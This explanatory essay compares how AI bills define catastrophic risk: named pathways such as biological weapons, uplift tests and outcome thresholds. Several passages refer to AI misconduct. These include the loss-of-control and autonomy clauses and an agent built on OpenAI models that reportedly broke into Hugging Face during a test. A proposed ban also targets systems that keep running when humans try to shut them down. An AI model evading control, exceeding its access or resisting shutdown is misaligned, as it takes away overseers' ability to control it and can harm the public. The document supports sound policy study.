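# Should AI law name biological weapons, or regulate uplift and catastrophic outcomes?

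## How a rule decides which AI dangers it covers

Many lawmakers who write rules for advanced AI list the dangers those rules cover, usually starting with help in making a biological weapon. Some critics object that the worst misuse of AI may be one that nobody has thought to list. Others doubt that AI needs its own rules, since the law already forbids murder, sabotage and making biological weapons. The dispute depends on a few terms, some of which people on every side use loosely.

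### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a definition that changes as the field advances: a model counts if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A changing definition is awkward in a statute, and legislators have tended to use a number instead. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in the first training run and in the developer's later improvements to the model (reproduced in the online archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

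Older AI systems mostly did one job each. A bank that wanted to score loan applications, for example, trained a model on past loans. Developers of general-purpose language models instead train a model to fill in words hidden from an enormous body of text, which doesn't tie it to any particular use. The finished model can write a children's story, draft a contract, debug software or rank job applicants, so a lawmaker can't judge its danger from a single purpose. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that such a model makes a poor target for regulation, because its uses have little in common except technical properties such as size and computing power, which are weak guides to harm.

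"Catastrophic" covers very different magnitudes. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the word for something like several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, use a broader category, "intolerable" risks, which includes large-scale discrimination and the decay of democratic norms. These harms may build up over years without any single incident. The statutory sense is the one that matters for the legal texts, and it includes events on the scale of a bad train crash.

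### What can trigger a rule

Suppose a town council worries that someone will use the lessons at the local locksmithing school to commit crimes. The council can base a by-law on a named misuse, a capability, uplift or an outcome.

The simplest by-law names the misuse by requiring the school to take precautions against students who plan to rob a bank. Its meaning is clear, so the school knows what to look for. But it doesn't cover a student who plans to empty the hospital pharmacy, however much harm that would do. This kind of by-law is a named-harm rule, which applies only to the pathways listed in its text. A pathway is a means of causing a catastrophe, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Drafters can extend the list with a catch-all clause, for example "or any other break-in of comparable gravity".

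A council that doesn't want to guess at motives can look at what the course teaches. Under a capability-based rule, the school needs a licence once its graduates can open a high-security lock within ten minutes, which an inspector can check with a lock and a stopwatch. The rule applies whatever the graduates intend, and even if the library across the street has a book that teaches the same technique. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk, in its safety framework of April 2025, is of this type. A model reaches it if, among other things, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI specified no comparison with what attackers could do without the model.

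Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the best alternative available, which is called the baseline. To apply an uplift-based rule, the council would compare people who took the lock-picking course with people who had the library book and some online videos. If 60 in 100 course students open the lock and only 20 in 100 of the others do, the course has tripled the success rate. If 60 in 100 succeed in both groups, the uplift is zero, and the by-law would not cover the school, even though most of its graduates can pick the lock. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call for AI evaluators to make this kind of comparison. They argue that evaluators now mostly check whether a model ever produces dangerous content, which doesn't show how much more harm a user could do with it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled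 Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not show.

A model's measured uplift depends on the baseline. If the baseline includes other AI models already available, each new model can add almost nothing to it, even as the number of people able to cause harm keeps growing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this problem among developers who measure their models against competitors' models, which can let the total risk rise without anyone noticing.

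An outcome-based rule names no lock. The school must take reasonable precautions against any crime that its teaching could help along and that would cost more than $1 million. The rule covers the bank, the pharmacy, and the graduate who jams every door in the hospital, a crime that no councillor had imagined. The drawback is that the school has to estimate how likely such crimes are before it knows what it must do. Some industries work under numerical risk limits. In US aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues think risk limits are the more principled basis for AI as well, but they judge present estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle decisions. They advise using risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds.

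Uplift and outcome are easy to confuse. A course that turns beginners into experts at picking bicycle locks provides a lot of uplift but threatens little harm. An extra tip about the lock on the town's waterworks might improve a burglar's odds by only a few per cent, yet matter far more.

The 10^26 training compute threshold determines which developers have to comply, but it doesn't specify which dangers they must guard against. Koessler and colleagues treat training compute as a first filter that is a very imperfect guide to risk but that developers can measure and even forecast early on.

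### Which pathways, and compared with what

A rule's scope depends on two independent choices. The first is whether the rule is pathway-specific, covering only listed routes to catastrophe, or pathway-general, covering every route. The second is whether the regulator looks at what a model can do or at its uplift, meaning what it adds to the baseline. The council could therefore pick any of four by-laws, including one that lists pathways and tests for uplift on each.

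| The school needs a licence if its graduates... | What they can do | What the course adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway-specific | can open a bank vault | open bank vaults far more often than people with the library book |
| Pathway-general | can open any lock that guards against a large loss | open any such lock far more often than people with the library book |

Some developers' safety frameworks clearly combine an uplift test with a list of named weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one in which the threshold is "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, enough for a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. A model that gave the same person an equally deadly means outside those four categories would not meet the threshold. Switching to an uplift test therefore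 does not address concerns about unlisted dangers as long as the list stays. Nor does a general clause answer the objection that a rule burdens models for repeating information found in any library.

The choice between capability and uplift also affects which models a rule covers. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025 required both uplift and additional expected harm "at severe scale". According to Anterola and colleagues, the same model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold but not Google's.

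Their paper also offers a piece of arithmetic that shows how uplift, outcome and pathway fit together. For any one pathway, the harm to expect in a year is:

attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose burglars in the town try 200 shop doors a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs $5,000. The expected loss is $100,000. If the course raises the success rate to three in ten and changes nothing else, the loss rises to $300,000, so the course has added $200,000 on that pathway. Repeating the calculation for banks, pharmacies and every other target, then adding the results, gives the total harm that the course adds. A pathway-specific rule covers one term of that total, while a pathway-general rule covers all of them. But nobody can estimate the harm from a pathway that nobody has thought of, so a general rule may cover unforeseen dangers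 and still leave them out of the calculation. Harm from familiar pathways is also hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues offer their cyber figures only as illustration, and for biology they found the evidence too thin to support a number.

Actual legal texts mix these elements. Under SB 53, a risk must meet the harm threshold and come through one of a short list of pathways. The law excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model). That exclusion is a small uplift test whose baseline leaves out rival AI systems. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion among the amendments to the bill, along with a change that folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". A draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic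 has circulated in Congress has a similar structure, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could block a model only over a near-term risk that exceeded the same 50-person or $1 billion threshold and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

### When a rule applies and whom it binds

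An after-the-fact rule punishes or compensates once the harm has happened, as the council would do if it left the school alone and jailed burglars. Before-the-fact rules include licences, inspections and compulsory precautions. The difference matters particularly for outcome-based rules, because a court can count the deaths and assess the damage after the event, whereas a regulator who acts beforehand has only a forecast.

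Raman and colleagues argue for acting before harm occurs, even if that means accepting "good, not perfect" thresholds. Wang and colleagues are warier of rules aimed at a technology, but they make an exception for severe and plausible dangers that other law can't practically handle. They write that remedies after the fact may be inadequate where the damage is catastrophic or irreversible. But a rule that applies before harm occurs covers every developer, including the great majority whose models will never contribute to a disaster.

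SB 53 mostly requires precautions. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new frontier model. Once a critical safety incident has happened, they must notify the state within 15 days of discovering it. In Congress, the Frontier Act of July 2026 would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September 2026 also calls for precautions, mainly internal and external audits, but it is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

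Burglary law is technology-neutral because it forbids the conduct or the harm however a person brings it about, whether by picking a lock or smashing a window. People can evade a technology-specific law by changing their method. Wang and colleagues give the example of European legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique. Seed producers used chemicals and radiation to induce genetic changes instead, and got crops with similar commercial traits that the rules didn't cover.

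Lawmakers also have to decide who must obey a rule. This could include the developer, the user and the supplier of materials, and there are often other firms between developer and user that adapt the model or build it into products. Courts have generally been reluctant to blame the makers of general-purpose tools. As Wang and colleagues observe, nobody holds telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone, and liability usually depends on whether the maker could have foreseen the harm. They don't excuse developers on that basis, because developers are few and keep control over the systems they release. Criminal law naturally targets the user, but someone intent on mass murder may be hard to deter. Suppliers matter because someone who wants a biological weapon needs materials and a laboratory as well as advice. Governments can require sellers to screen orders and laboratories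 to hold licences, whether the buyer's knowledge came from a model or a textbook.

### The three positions

The first position is that lawmakers should name the dangers, with biological weapons at or near the top, so that developers know what to test for and regulators know what to enforce. The second is that duties should depend on how much a model adds to a person's power to do mass harm, or on the size of the harm, whatever the pathway, because the worst misuse may be one nobody has named. The third is that existing law already covers the harm and AI needs no special rules. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports a similar statement from Trump, that existing authorities provide adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies.

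## What current laws and bills name, and what they leave out

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, listed three kinds of catastrophe and included a clause for other harms of comparable severity. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which became law in 2025, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, have lists but no such clause. If a person uses a model to kill on a large scale by a means that isn't listed, neither text covers it, although both cover the same killing if the model acts alone.

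### The definitions

The term in SB 1047 was "critical harm". The bill went through several versions, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) sets out the one from June of that year. It had four parts:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
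- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts autonomously, where the same conduct by a human would be a serious or violent felony;
- "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity".

Developers could compare a new danger with the named harms. A harm that cost $5 million, for example, would clearly have fallen short. Deaths were harder to compare because the committee's summary gives no figure for "mass casualties".

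SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk" instead. Under the codified definition, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon (the weapons clause);
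- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it (the autonomy clause);
- evades the control of its developer or user (the loss-of-control clause).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies most of this, including both thresholds, but its weapons clause adds "cyber weapon" to the four CBRN categories and replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available".

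The second change matters because SB 53's test is how good the help is, while the FRONTIER Act's test is whether people could get it elsewhere. For example, a model might patiently coach a beginner at a level any graduate student could match. SB 53 may not cover this, because it arguably isn't expert-level assistance. The FRONTIER Act does cover it if no such coach is available to the public.

| | SB 1047 (June 2024 version) | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (as introduced) |
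|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | Same as SB 53 |
| Named pathways | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious or violent felonies by an autonomous model | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and four crimes by a model without human oversight; loss of control | Same as SB 53, plus cyber weapons |
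| Catch-all | Yes, for harms of comparable severity | No | No |
| Can officials add a pathway? | No, though the catch-all made this less necessary | No | No |

Anthropic's draft federal bill, as Baker Botts described it in October 2026, also combines that harm threshold with a short list of pathways. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have a separate proposal, which Cruz described as covering "biological or nuclear threats". It is unclear from that phrase whether the proposal covers only those two threats or whether they are examples.

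The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act, from the office of the bill's co-author Rep. Lori Trahan, groups New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 with SB 53 as "closely related" state statutes. As introduced, the bill is meant to displace all three.

### How the parts of the definition fit together

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require both a large enough harm and a listed pathway. A disaster with 60 deaths would not count without a listed pathway, nor would a biological weapon that could only ever injure ten people. The deaths or damage must arise "from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following", followed by the list of pathways. Some summaries wrongly present the two requirements as alternatives. Even the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) omits the pathways from its opening synopsis, which describes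 catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, though it gives the full definition on the next page.

Neither text counts a fall in the value of shares as property damage. If someone used a model to set off a stock market crash that wiped out $500 billion in share value, that loss alone would not meet the $1 billion threshold.

"Materially contribute" is a weaker requirement than "cause", since a model can contribute to harm for which a person is mainly responsible. Neither text defines the phrase, but both exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model's own contribution was immaterial. A model can also contribute materially without providing uplift. It might help substantially with an attack that would have succeeded without it, just as a getaway driver contributes to a robbery even if the gang had a second driver ready.

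Both texts exclude publicly accessible information, which deals with part of that problem. The exclusion covers a model that repeats a textbook chapter. It's less clear whether it covers a model that answers a reader's questions about the chapter and identifies what the reader has misunderstood, since no book can do that and the exclusion mentions only information. A developer could argue that it still applies because every fact in the conversation was publicly accessible.

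The FRONTIER Act tests for public availability twice, in different terms. Its exclusion, like SB 53's, does not count other AI models as public sources. But its weapons clause covers only assistance that "is not publicly available", and does not specify whether a rival's chatbot counts as public. If one company released a model that gave dangerous help to anyone who asked, a second company could argue that the help was already publicly available, and that its own model therefore fell outside the weapons clause. If a court agreed, each reckless release would loosen the rules for the next developer. The drafters could prevent this by repeating the exclusion's words, "from a source other than a foundation model", in the weapons clause.

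Neither text defines "single incident." An explosion is clearly one incident, but 30 attacks in a month by the same group using the same model could be one incident or 30. If each attack injured 40 people, the definition might not cover any of the 1,200 victims.

### Four cases

The differences are easier to see with examples. In the first three cases below, assume that the harm is far above every threshold.

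| Case | SB 1047 (June 2024 version) | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps a novice towards a biological weapon | Covered | Covered if the help is expert-level | Covered if the help isn't publicly available |
| A person directs a cyberattack with a model's help | Covered if the target is critical infrastructure, and perhaps otherwise through the catch-all | Not covered | Covered if the model helps develop or release a "cyber weapon" |
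| A person directs an attack by an unlisted means, with a model's help | Covered by the catch-all | Not covered | Not covered |
| The harm is large in total but spread over many small incidents | Covered for related cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, arguable otherwise | Not covered | Not covered |

SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and SB 1047 all cover biological weapons, the case all their drafters had in mind. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply to foreseeable risks, so a developer whose tests show that a model could bring a novice most of the way to making a biological weapon has to treat that risk as catastrophic before anyone misuses the model. SB 1047 required developers to assess whether a model could cause or enable a critical harm before they released it.

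SB 53 leaves out cyberattacks that people meaningfully supervise. Its weapons clause covers only CBRN weapons, and its autonomy clause covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The law therefore covers the risk of a model shutting down a region's hospitals on its own initiative, but not the risk of the same model doing so under a criminal gang's close supervision.

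How much this matters depends on how one interprets "meaningful". Suppose a gang member picks a target on Friday evening, leaves the model running and comes back on Monday. One could say that a person directed the attack, or that the model ran unsupervised all weekend. As models take on longer tasks, more attacks will follow this pattern, and SB 53 may cover more of them without any change in its wording.

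The FRONTIER Act closes most of the gap by adding "cyber weapon" to its weapons clause, which applies whether or not a person is in charge. But the bill doesn't define the term. Software built to disable a power grid presumably qualifies, but advice on which company to attack, or when its staff are likely to be away, might not, even if it helps the attacker. SB 1047 avoided this question by naming cyberattacks instead of cyber weapons, although that part of its definition covered only attacks on critical infrastructure.

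SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't cover a person who uses a model to cause harm by a means they don't list, however great the harm. The weapons clause applies only to the named weapons, and the autonomy clause doesn't apply because a person is in charge. The loss-of-control clause is about a model that evades control, and a model that does what its user asks hasn't evaded anyone in the ordinary sense. A regulator might still argue that a user who gets round a model's safeguards has taken it out of its developer's control.

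The definitions do cover unforeseen means when the model acts alone, because the autonomy clause names crimes such as murder, regardless of the method. Both texts would cover a model that killed 60 people on its own initiative in a way nobody had ever thought of, but not a person who used the model to kill 60,000 people in the same way.

SB 1047's catch-all would have covered the person as well. But the bill required developers to identify specific tests that would give "reasonable assurance" against critical harms. A developer can test whether a model helps with a known kind of weapon, but it's hard to see what test would give assurance about a means that nobody has described. A catch-all is more useful once someone inside or outside the company has noticed a particular new danger, because the developer then can't dismiss it because it isn't on a list.

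Suppose criminals use a model to steal $10 million from each of 200 businesses. The thefts total $2 billion, twice the $1 billion threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, but neither covers them unless a court treats the whole campaign as a single incident. Both name "theft by false pretense", which is roughly what most people call fraud. But fraudsters usually take modest sums from many victims, and a single fraud worth more than $1 billion is rare, so the single-incident requirement removes most of what naming fraud might have added.

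SB 1047 allowed damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to accumulate "over multiple related incidents". The rest of the definition did not include those words, and a defendant would surely have pointed out the omission.

### What depends on the definition

The definition determines how much of a developer's conduct the law regulates. SB 1047 combined the broadest definition with the strictest duties. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm and, from 2028, required them to obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor. The attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. Where there was harm or an imminent threat, he could also have asked a court to order the model shut down or deleted. A developer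 who misjudged what "comparable severity" meant could therefore have lost the model.

SB 53 has a narrower definition and lighter duties. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's author removed independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, among other changes, to satisfy opponents. The remaining duties are mostly disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their plans and reports and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of frontier models. The law doesn't require developers to publish anything about dangers it doesn't list, though they are free to study them.

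The list also limits whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public "resulting from a catastrophic risk". That covers an employee who warns the attorney general that a model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon, but not one who sends the same kind of warning about an unlisted weapon. California's general whistleblower law might protect the second employee, but it covers disclosures about violations of the law, and the company may not have violated any. This seems a poor result, because employees are among the people most likely to notice a new danger first.

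The FRONTIER Act has three tiers of duties. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the federal government of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Larger companies must also write a risk plan and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they follow it. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether their plan and safeguards are good enough and to report at least every six months.

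Under the bill's standard for "good enough," a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't limit which benefits count, so a developer can include everything from new medicines to faster bookkeeping. It counts only the risks it defines, however. An assessor who found a grave danger by an unlisted pathway could presumably mention it in the report, but it would not count in the comparison.

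#### Emergency orders

The strongest power in the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the secretary can issue it without advance notice if the danger leaves no time for it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after a new finding. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeys faces up to ten years in prison.

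An imminent catastrophic risk is a catastrophic risk that is present or impending, so both the harm threshold and the list apply. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the section as "the exclusive means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model" on those grounds. The bill's text explicitly includes the president, and it lets a developer sue over any restriction that an official imposes by other means.

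Suppose officials learn that people are using a newly released model to prepare a mass killing. If they are preparing it with a biological weapon, the secretary could suspend the model that day, and no other official could restrict it because of that risk. If they are preparing it by an unlisted means, the secretary couldn't use the emergency power. The exclusivity clause wouldn't stop other agencies from acting, because it covers only action against an imminent catastrophic risk as defined. But they would have to find a power to restrict the model in some other law, while the developer's lawyers argued that there wasn't one. The list matters far more here than in SB 53, where the worst result of an omission is usually that a report doesn't cover the omitted risk.

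#### Incident reports

Duties to report incidents depend less on the list. SB 53's "critical safety incidents" include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a loss of control, if either leads to death or bodily injury by any pathway. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so its wording makes any loss of control over a frontier model reportable.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. On its face, the bill would not cover the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)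 points out that it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

The FRONTIER Act's loss-of-control wording has no exception for tests, so a similar breach could well be reportable under it, even without 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, it would probably not be reportable as a loss of control unless somebody was hurt.

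#### State laws

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The first two depend on the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, so a state could argue that it remained free to require disclosures or audits about dangers the definition omits. Its case would be weaker on incident reporting, which the bill describes more broadly as "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". The short federal list might therefore leave states some room to regulate other dangers, though developers would certainly challenge those rules in court.

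### Who could change the list

No official can add a new danger to either list. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the law every year, but the review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, not the pathways, and the department can only make recommendations to the legislature. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but the bill's author removed that power.

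The FRONTIER Act creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security who can write regulations, including minimum requirements for developers' risk plans, licensing rules for verification organizations, and criteria for deciding when a company has substantially modified a model. None of these powers covers the definition of catastrophic risk. The under secretary also couldn't require companies to plan for other dangers, because the bill defines a risk plan as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks.

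The under secretary can raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Officials could therefore release developers from the rules as the technology became cheaper. Covering a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous, or adding a pathway, would take an act of Congress.

SB 1047 would also have let regulators decide only how large a model had to be for the bill to cover it. From 2027, a new state body would have updated the computing thresholds each year, while the requirement that training cost more than $100 million stayed fixed. The catch-all, rather than a regulator's power to add pathways, would have extended the bill to dangers it did not name, and no official would have had to act first. Developers would have had less warning as a result, because a company may learn that a harm was "comparable" only when the attorney general sues. When a regulator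 adds a danger to a list, the date the duty begins is public.

The undefined terms leave some room for interpretation. Officials might read "cyber weapon" broadly, for instance, or decide that "release" includes helping to choose where to use a weapon. But these readings would stretch the categories already on the list, and a court could still reject such an interpretation.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

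SB 53 was in force, and New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois had also passed its bill, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among the developments that preceded the Great American AI Act. Trahan, a Democrat, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published that discussion draft in June. It would have restricted state laws for three years, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of it.

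Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, among others. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but Congress had not passed it by then.

The bill's authors have since diverged. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version, which would leave state laws in place where they protect people more than the federal rules do. The federal rules would then be a minimum rather than the single national standard the industry had wanted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days after the summary that the full text was still unpublished. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*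 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

Politico also reported that the revision would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. None of the reported changes is a catch-all. Trahan responded to a newly prominent danger by naming it, which suggests that lawmakers will probably keep extending these bills by naming more dangers. The change to state preemption may matter more for unlisted dangers, because states could keep broader definitions.

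Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's supporters will have to reintroduce it in some form. They would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and AP describes him as hostile to anything that could hinder the industry. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will be one of the new House members. Crowell & Moring report that he wants federal rules on catastrophic risk, with independently verified safety standards and fines for violations.

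Some members of Congress have proposals that don't depend on a list of weapons. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would prohibit the release of systems with certain abilities, such as getting into secured computer systems without authorization or continuing to run when a human tries to shut them down. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would make it a crime to deploy a model that results in the destruction of civilian populations. As Crowell & Moring describe it, the offence would cover that result whatever means the killer used.

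## Why biological weapons head the list

Khanna's planned offence is unusual because it names no weapon. Most drafters do name weapons, and biological ones get the most attention from developers and testers. The case for a named-harm rule that starts with them has five premises:

- a biological attack could do extreme harm that is hard to reverse;
- experts can describe how a model's help would lead to that harm, and can test for it;
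- almost everyone agrees that making such a weapon is wrong;
- a listed duty gives developers fair notice, and a regulator can enforce it;
- a narrow bill has a better chance of passing.

An outcome-based rule would also cover biological weapons, so the severity of the harm is not by itself a reason to prefer a list. The case for naming them in law instead of relying on general wording depends on the other four premises.

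### The severity of the harm

Unlike a bomb, an infection can spread to people the attacker never came close to, and nobody can recall it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, estimates that wide access to the means of creating a new biological threat as severe as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths. It adds that society would have few safeguards. One reason, according to the earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), is that vaccines and other defences against new threats are much weaker or don't exist.

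Nuclear weapons could be as destructive as biological ones, but knowledge is a smaller part of what a would-be builder lacks. OpenAI points out that a working nuclear weapon takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment. In 2023 OpenAI judged the material requirements for biological and chemical weapons "not as onerous". A language model mainly supplies advice, which could matter more where materials are less of an obstacle. OpenAI gives testing for biological weapons priority over testing for chemical ones because the worst case for biological weapons is worse.

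A biological attack could be severe even if AI contributed little to it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues that even non-experts can already cause biological harm without AI. It warns that focusing only on AI may distract from gaps in ordinary biosecurity, such as weak controls on materials. A lawmaker who accepts this may still want biological weapons on the list, but needs evidence that AI models make an attack easier.

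### A danger that developers can test for

CSET advises policymakers to "identify clearly defined scenarios of concern and design policies to target them". It reasons that different people using different tools pose different risks, and a safeguard that works against one may do nothing against another. For example, a chatbot that refuses dangerous questions may stop a novice who depends on its explanations, but not an expert who uses specialised design software. CSET also observes that a design on a computer harms nobody until someone physically produces it. An attack therefore has several steps, and testers can check which ones a model makes easier.

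OpenAI does roughly this. Biologists and other specialists write test questions for five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. The company runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and can follow up with expert reviews or laboratory studies. Outside researchers have their own tests. In testimony to a House subcommittee, the physician and biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu described a test of virology knowledge on which some language models beat expert virologists (Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). Such tests measure what a model knows, but only trials with people can show how much a novice gains from using it.

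A clear scenario also allows narrower safeguards. According to Pannu, the latest language models answer many biology questions and refuse only those related to weapons. In 2023, OpenAI gave three reasons for dividing dangers into separate categories: testers can adapt a model to be as dangerous as possible in one field, specialists can design the tests for that field, and safeguards for that field reduce the need for "broader, more disruptive actions".

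Filters for biological misuse are narrow, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, acknowledges that they may still block many legitimate scientific questions. A developer required to guard against every conceivable catastrophe would have to guess which questions to block, and would probably block more harmless ones.

### Agreement, fair notice and enforcement

Hardly anyone defends biological weapons, and an international convention bans them, so a developer who refuses to help make one takes no side in a current political dispute. Persuasion is a harder case because a model that writes very effective campaign leaflets helps one party and hurts another, and voters will disagree about whether that is a harm at all.

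The agreement, however, is about the weapon, not the research. Pannu gives the example of an AI model that can design a harmless virus to carry gene therapy into the body. Someone could use the same model to design a more dangerous virus. A law that names biological weapons still leaves the developer to decide which research is too close to a weapon.

Pannu's solution is a more detailed list. She asks Congress to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define "capabilities of concern" for a narrow subset of specialised models trained on biological data. Unlike SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, her proposal would let officials update the list, and the centre would reassess its definitions at least every six months. She argues that clear standards also help researchers, who can pursue ambitious work without fear of causing harm by accident. Her proposal does not cover general-purpose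 models, but the argument about notice applies to them too.

Naming a danger makes it easier for a company to commit in advance to a response. OpenAI promises that if a model reaches the "Critical" level in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders can then ask whether a model reached that level and whether the company stopped. It's hard to imagine a comparable promise about a danger the company can't describe.

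But a rule that names a danger may still be hard to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many of the thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, but according to the study, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. For example, a regulator would have almost nothing to enforce in a promise to "keep biological risk acceptable", even though the promise names the danger.

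### Whether a narrow bill can pass

California's experience fits the political argument, since SB 53 became law without the catch-all clause of the vetoed SB 1047. But SB 53 also imposed lighter duties, so it is unclear how much the shorter definition helped it pass.

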